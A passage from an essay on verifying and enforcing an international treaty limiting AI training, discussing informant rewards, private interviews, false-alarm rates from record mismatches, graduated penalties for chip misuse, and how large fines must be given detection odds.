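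The draft doesn't offer informants money, because governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country. Wasil and colleagues recommend financial rewards and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. That model works for companies that can be fined, but rewards for exposing a secret government project would have to come from a separate fund.

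Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined employer could stop staff from contacting inspectors. Regular interviews would help because employees wouldn't have to initiate contact. The MIRI draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers but lets the researcher's own government oversee the conversation. Few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from that state, so the treaty should allow private interviews. Ideally, everyone would be asked routine questions, so that nobody stands out by attending.

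### False alarms

A mistaken visit wastes inspectors' time, interrupts a business and may expose its secrets. Too many mistaken visits would also turn governments against the treaty. Even careful clerks will cause some by mistyping serial numbers. If they get one in a thousand wrong, 20,000 transfers a quarter will produce about 20 apparent mismatches without any cheating.

Independent evidence can reduce the number of mistaken visits. The better list of suspicious sites had 50 entries, of which 46 were honest. If inspectors checked it against electricity data that flags 90 per cent of abused sites but only 10 per cent of honest ones, about eight sites would remain, nearly half of them abused. The extra check would miss one in ten of the abused sites on the list, but this is a reasonable trade-off for avoiding some 40 visits to honest owners.

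The two records must be independent, however. A flood can disrupt deliveries, logs and power readings at once, so three anomalies at a flooded site may be only one piece of evidence. Reports from three intelligence agencies may also be only one piece of evidence if all three agencies spoke to the same informant.

Inspectors should therefore begin with the check that takes the least effort. If a serial number doesn't match, they can ask for a photograph of the label. If the power readings disagree with the log, they can check another meter before sending a team. But if they suspect a large training run, it could finish during the five-day wait for a written answer, so the operator should switch the chips off or admit inspectors the same day. The treaty should provide compensation to honest operators for the interruption.

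### After a confirmed abuse

Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement mostly to future work, but say that small-scale chip smuggling should bring a weaker response than an unauthorised training run. The MIRI draft has few mild responses meant for small abuses. Under Article XI, the Council may order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips, or call for sanctions. Article XII allows even sabotage, seizure and military strikes, as a last resort against an attempt to build superintelligence.

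The voting rules make mild penalties harder to impose than severe ones. A Council member could veto an order for more cameras in its own data centres, but another state could launch a cyberattack on those data centres without a vote if it had credible evidence of a dangerous project. The Council would review the attack only afterwards. A false alarm would be most dangerous if it prompted such an attack, so an automatic trigger should lead to an inspection and never directly to force.

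The natural first penalty for ordinary abuses is losing the exception. An owner that used an exempt cluster for forbidden training would have to move all its chips, including those in its other exempt clusters, to a declared site. It could still use them remotely for permitted work. An operator that invented an emergency would need inspectors' approval before restarting after its next emergency. These penalties should apply only to the offender and anyone who helped, not to hospitals and universities in the same country that did nothing wrong.

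Inspectors should then go back through the offender's earlier records, because the abuse they discovered may not have been the first. They could sensibly start from the last date on which they counted the chips themselves. If they can't establish what the missing chips did after that date, the treaty could have them count the most computation the chips could have done against the owner's future allowance. The 200 chips lost in the earlier shipping example would count as 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the quarter. This presumption would give owners a strong reason to keep good records, but it should affect only their allowance and not serve as proof of a crime.

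Fines must be larger when abuse is less likely to be caught. If inspectors have an 18.5 per cent chance of catching an abuse, the fine must be at least 5.4 times the expected gain to make cheating unprofitable, but if they have an 88 per cent chance, 1.14 times is enough. Better records make detection more likely, so they allow smaller fines. This reasoning works for a company trying to save money, but much less well for a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage.

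Governments should also have a reason to expose offenders in their own industry. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to report and stop it, but doesn't provide for lighter treatment in return. A state that promptly reports one of its companies should face only extra checks, and the company should pay the fine. Inspectors would still have to find and delete the model the company trained.
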